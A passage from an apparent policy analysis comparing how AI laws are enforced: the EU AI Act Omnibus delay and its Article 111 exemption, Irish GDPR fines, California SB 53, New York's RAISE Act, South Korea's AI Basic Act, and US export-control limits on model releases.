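| Built into a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of duties would have started. A company that had paid to be ready on time had therefore taken on an expense that its slower competitors could postpone.

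Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards developers would follow to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. EU laws of this kind need the approval of the Council, which consists of the member states' governments, so governments that had failed to name an authority helped approve a delay justified partly by that failure.

### Systems that may never have to comply

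The delay could have permanent effects because Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must still comply by 2030.

Under the Omnibus, whether a product sold in many copies has to meet the requirements depends on when the first copy of that type and model went on sale. If one company sells its first copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 and a competitor launches a nearly identical tool on 3 December, the competitor has to meet all the requirements. The first company can keep selling new copies for years without meeting any of them, as long as it doesn't change the design.

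*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system sold before the deadline "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". It also cites Lagodinsky, who warned that companies have an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early because those systems are subject to the most requirements.

The number of systems that stay exempt will depend on how often developers redesign them. Software companies update their products constantly, and a tool from 2027 may be hard to sell in 2030. But the law covers only "significant" changes, and developers will be the first to judge which ones qualify. A developer could also avoid improving a product to keep it exempt, which would be bad for the people it assesses.

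### Retreat or realistic timing

Critics see the Omnibus as a retreat under pressure from industry. In an analysis that Soares cites, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. At one consultation, the organisers asked a room of mostly companies which rules were unnecessarily burdensome. These figures show who had access to the Commission, but they are weaker evidence that access changed the result, because companies affected by a law will ask for more meetings about it anyway.

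Parts of the Omnibus permanently weaken duties. Companies that develop or use AI previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about it. Now they have to take measures that support such knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. A company could probably comply by offering one short course. Lawmakers amended the duty openly, saying that the old version was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. Late standards and missing authorities don't explain the change.

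The other view is that the EU delayed the high-risk duties because it recognized the limits of what it could enforce. If the duties had begun in August 2026, developers would have had to comply without finished standards, and many countries would have had nobody to check compliance. Developers might have produced paperwork that looked right but meant little.

The rest of the package partly supports this view. The Omnibus kept the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models on schedule and gave the office more responsibilities. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026. Lawmakers who only wanted to please industry would have had little reason to do any of this.

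The need for more time is a good reason for the Omnibus's new dates, but it doesn't justify widening the exemption under Article 111. Lawmakers could have given developers until December 2027 and still required systems first sold during the delay to comply once it ended. Instead, they moved the cut-off for the exemption along with the deadline, so a temporary problem with standards leads to a permanent exemption for 16 more months' worth of products.

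The reason for the delay will be clearer once the new dates arrive. The Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. If standards and authorities are in place by December 2027 and the duties begin, the delay will look like realistic scheduling. A second delay for the same reasons would be hard to explain that way, because governments would have had more than two years after their original deadline to choose a regulator.

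### What happened with data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, so it has a much longer record. National authorities enforce it and can fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its European headquarters usually takes the lead. For Google, Meta, Apple and several others, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

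The Irish authority had about 110 staff at the end of 2018 and about 145 at the end of 2020, roughly as many as the AI Office has now. In December 2020, two and a half years after the law took effect, it fined Twitter €450,000, its first fine for a large technology company in a cross-border case. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion.

The Irish authority did grow in those years, but a case against WhatsApp suggests that staff numbers were not the only reason for low fines. The authority's draft decision proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Authorities in other countries objected, and their joint European board told it to reconsider. In September 2021 the Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million. Both figures were based on the same investigation by the same staff, so a lack of capacity can't explain the difference. Disagreement about the law could, since the board also took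 a stricter view of what WhatsApp had done wrong. The board also intervened in Meta's case, telling the Irish authority to impose a fine it had not planned.

Christoph argues that the AI Act avoids part of this problem for general-purpose models, because the Commission issues the fines itself. A company can't get a more lenient regulator by moving its headquarters to another country. But no peer authority can order the Commission to be stricter, as the other authorities did with Ireland's. National authorities, some with few staff, will oversee most high-risk systems, so the GDPR's record is a better guide to how that part of the Act will be enforced.

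### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and build the most powerful models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law, and the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

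The company can still rewrite its framework, but within 30 days of a significant change it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change. A rule like this would have required xAI and Google DeepMind to justify the kind of unexplained changes that graders found in 2025.

The company still largely decides what its duty requires, so a vague framework is hard to violate. A prosecutor would have to prove what the company had promised before proving that it had broken the promise. In an early dispute in February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied the violation, saying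 the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53, which did not create a regulator. The office's lawyers also enforce the state's other laws, so their AI work competes with cases on fraud, housing and pollution. They also need technical experts to judge whether a developer followed its framework. California can afford to hire some, but the law doesn't require it to.

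The penalty is small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2%, compared with the EU's 3%, and the share falls as revenue grows. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over internal documents, which it might fear more than the fine. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, so the state may learn about a breach without an inspection.

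New York's RAISE Act provides more enforcement for a similar duty. It creates an office for AI developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can have broken it yet. The size of the new office's staff will be the first useful evidence of whether New York intends to enforce the law. Illinois's SB 315, the third of these laws, is too recent to have much of an enforcement record.

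### South Korea's small fine

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it sets extra duties for AI that can seriously affect people's lives. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the law. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

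Hiring more inspectors may not increase compliance when the fine is this small. If complying costs a company $100,000 more than it brings in, and the only penalty is a smaller fine, the company saves money by breaking the law even if it is certain to be caught.

Most companies care about more than the fine. A large Korean company may not want a public dispute with a ministry it deals with constantly, and the ministry can also order a company to correct a violation. A foreign developer with few Korean customers has less to lose. Legislators chose the low maximum, since writing a higher figure into the law would have required no extra government spending. They may have preferred to start gently while a new industry learned the rules, so the low maximum doesn't show that they wanted companies to ignore the law. The ministry is also responsible for promoting the AI industry, which gives it a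 reason to remain lenient.

### Control without a licensing law

The American federal government has controlled the release of AI models without a law requiring companies to get its approval. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create any licensing requirement.

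On 12 June the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic was able to restore on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, concluded that these actions amounted to a licensing system in practice.

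None of this required a new agency or a new budget. The Commerce Department already had export controls and officials to apply them, and it took two of the world's most capable models off the market in the same month as the order. The AI Office, with a detailed law and 145 staff, was still asking questions in November. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the office has to follow procedures that protect companies from arbitrary decisions, and stopping a release is easier than finding out whether a developer has managed its risks well. But it suggests that a government determined to control a product can do so with the powers and staff it already has.

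Control of this kind depends on the officials who exercise it. A later administration could stop exercising it without repealing anything, and the present one could treat two companies differently without having to explain why. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework. Companies can read the AI Act to find out what they have to do, but outsiders can't measure compliance with the voluntary framework because they don't know what the government has asked for.
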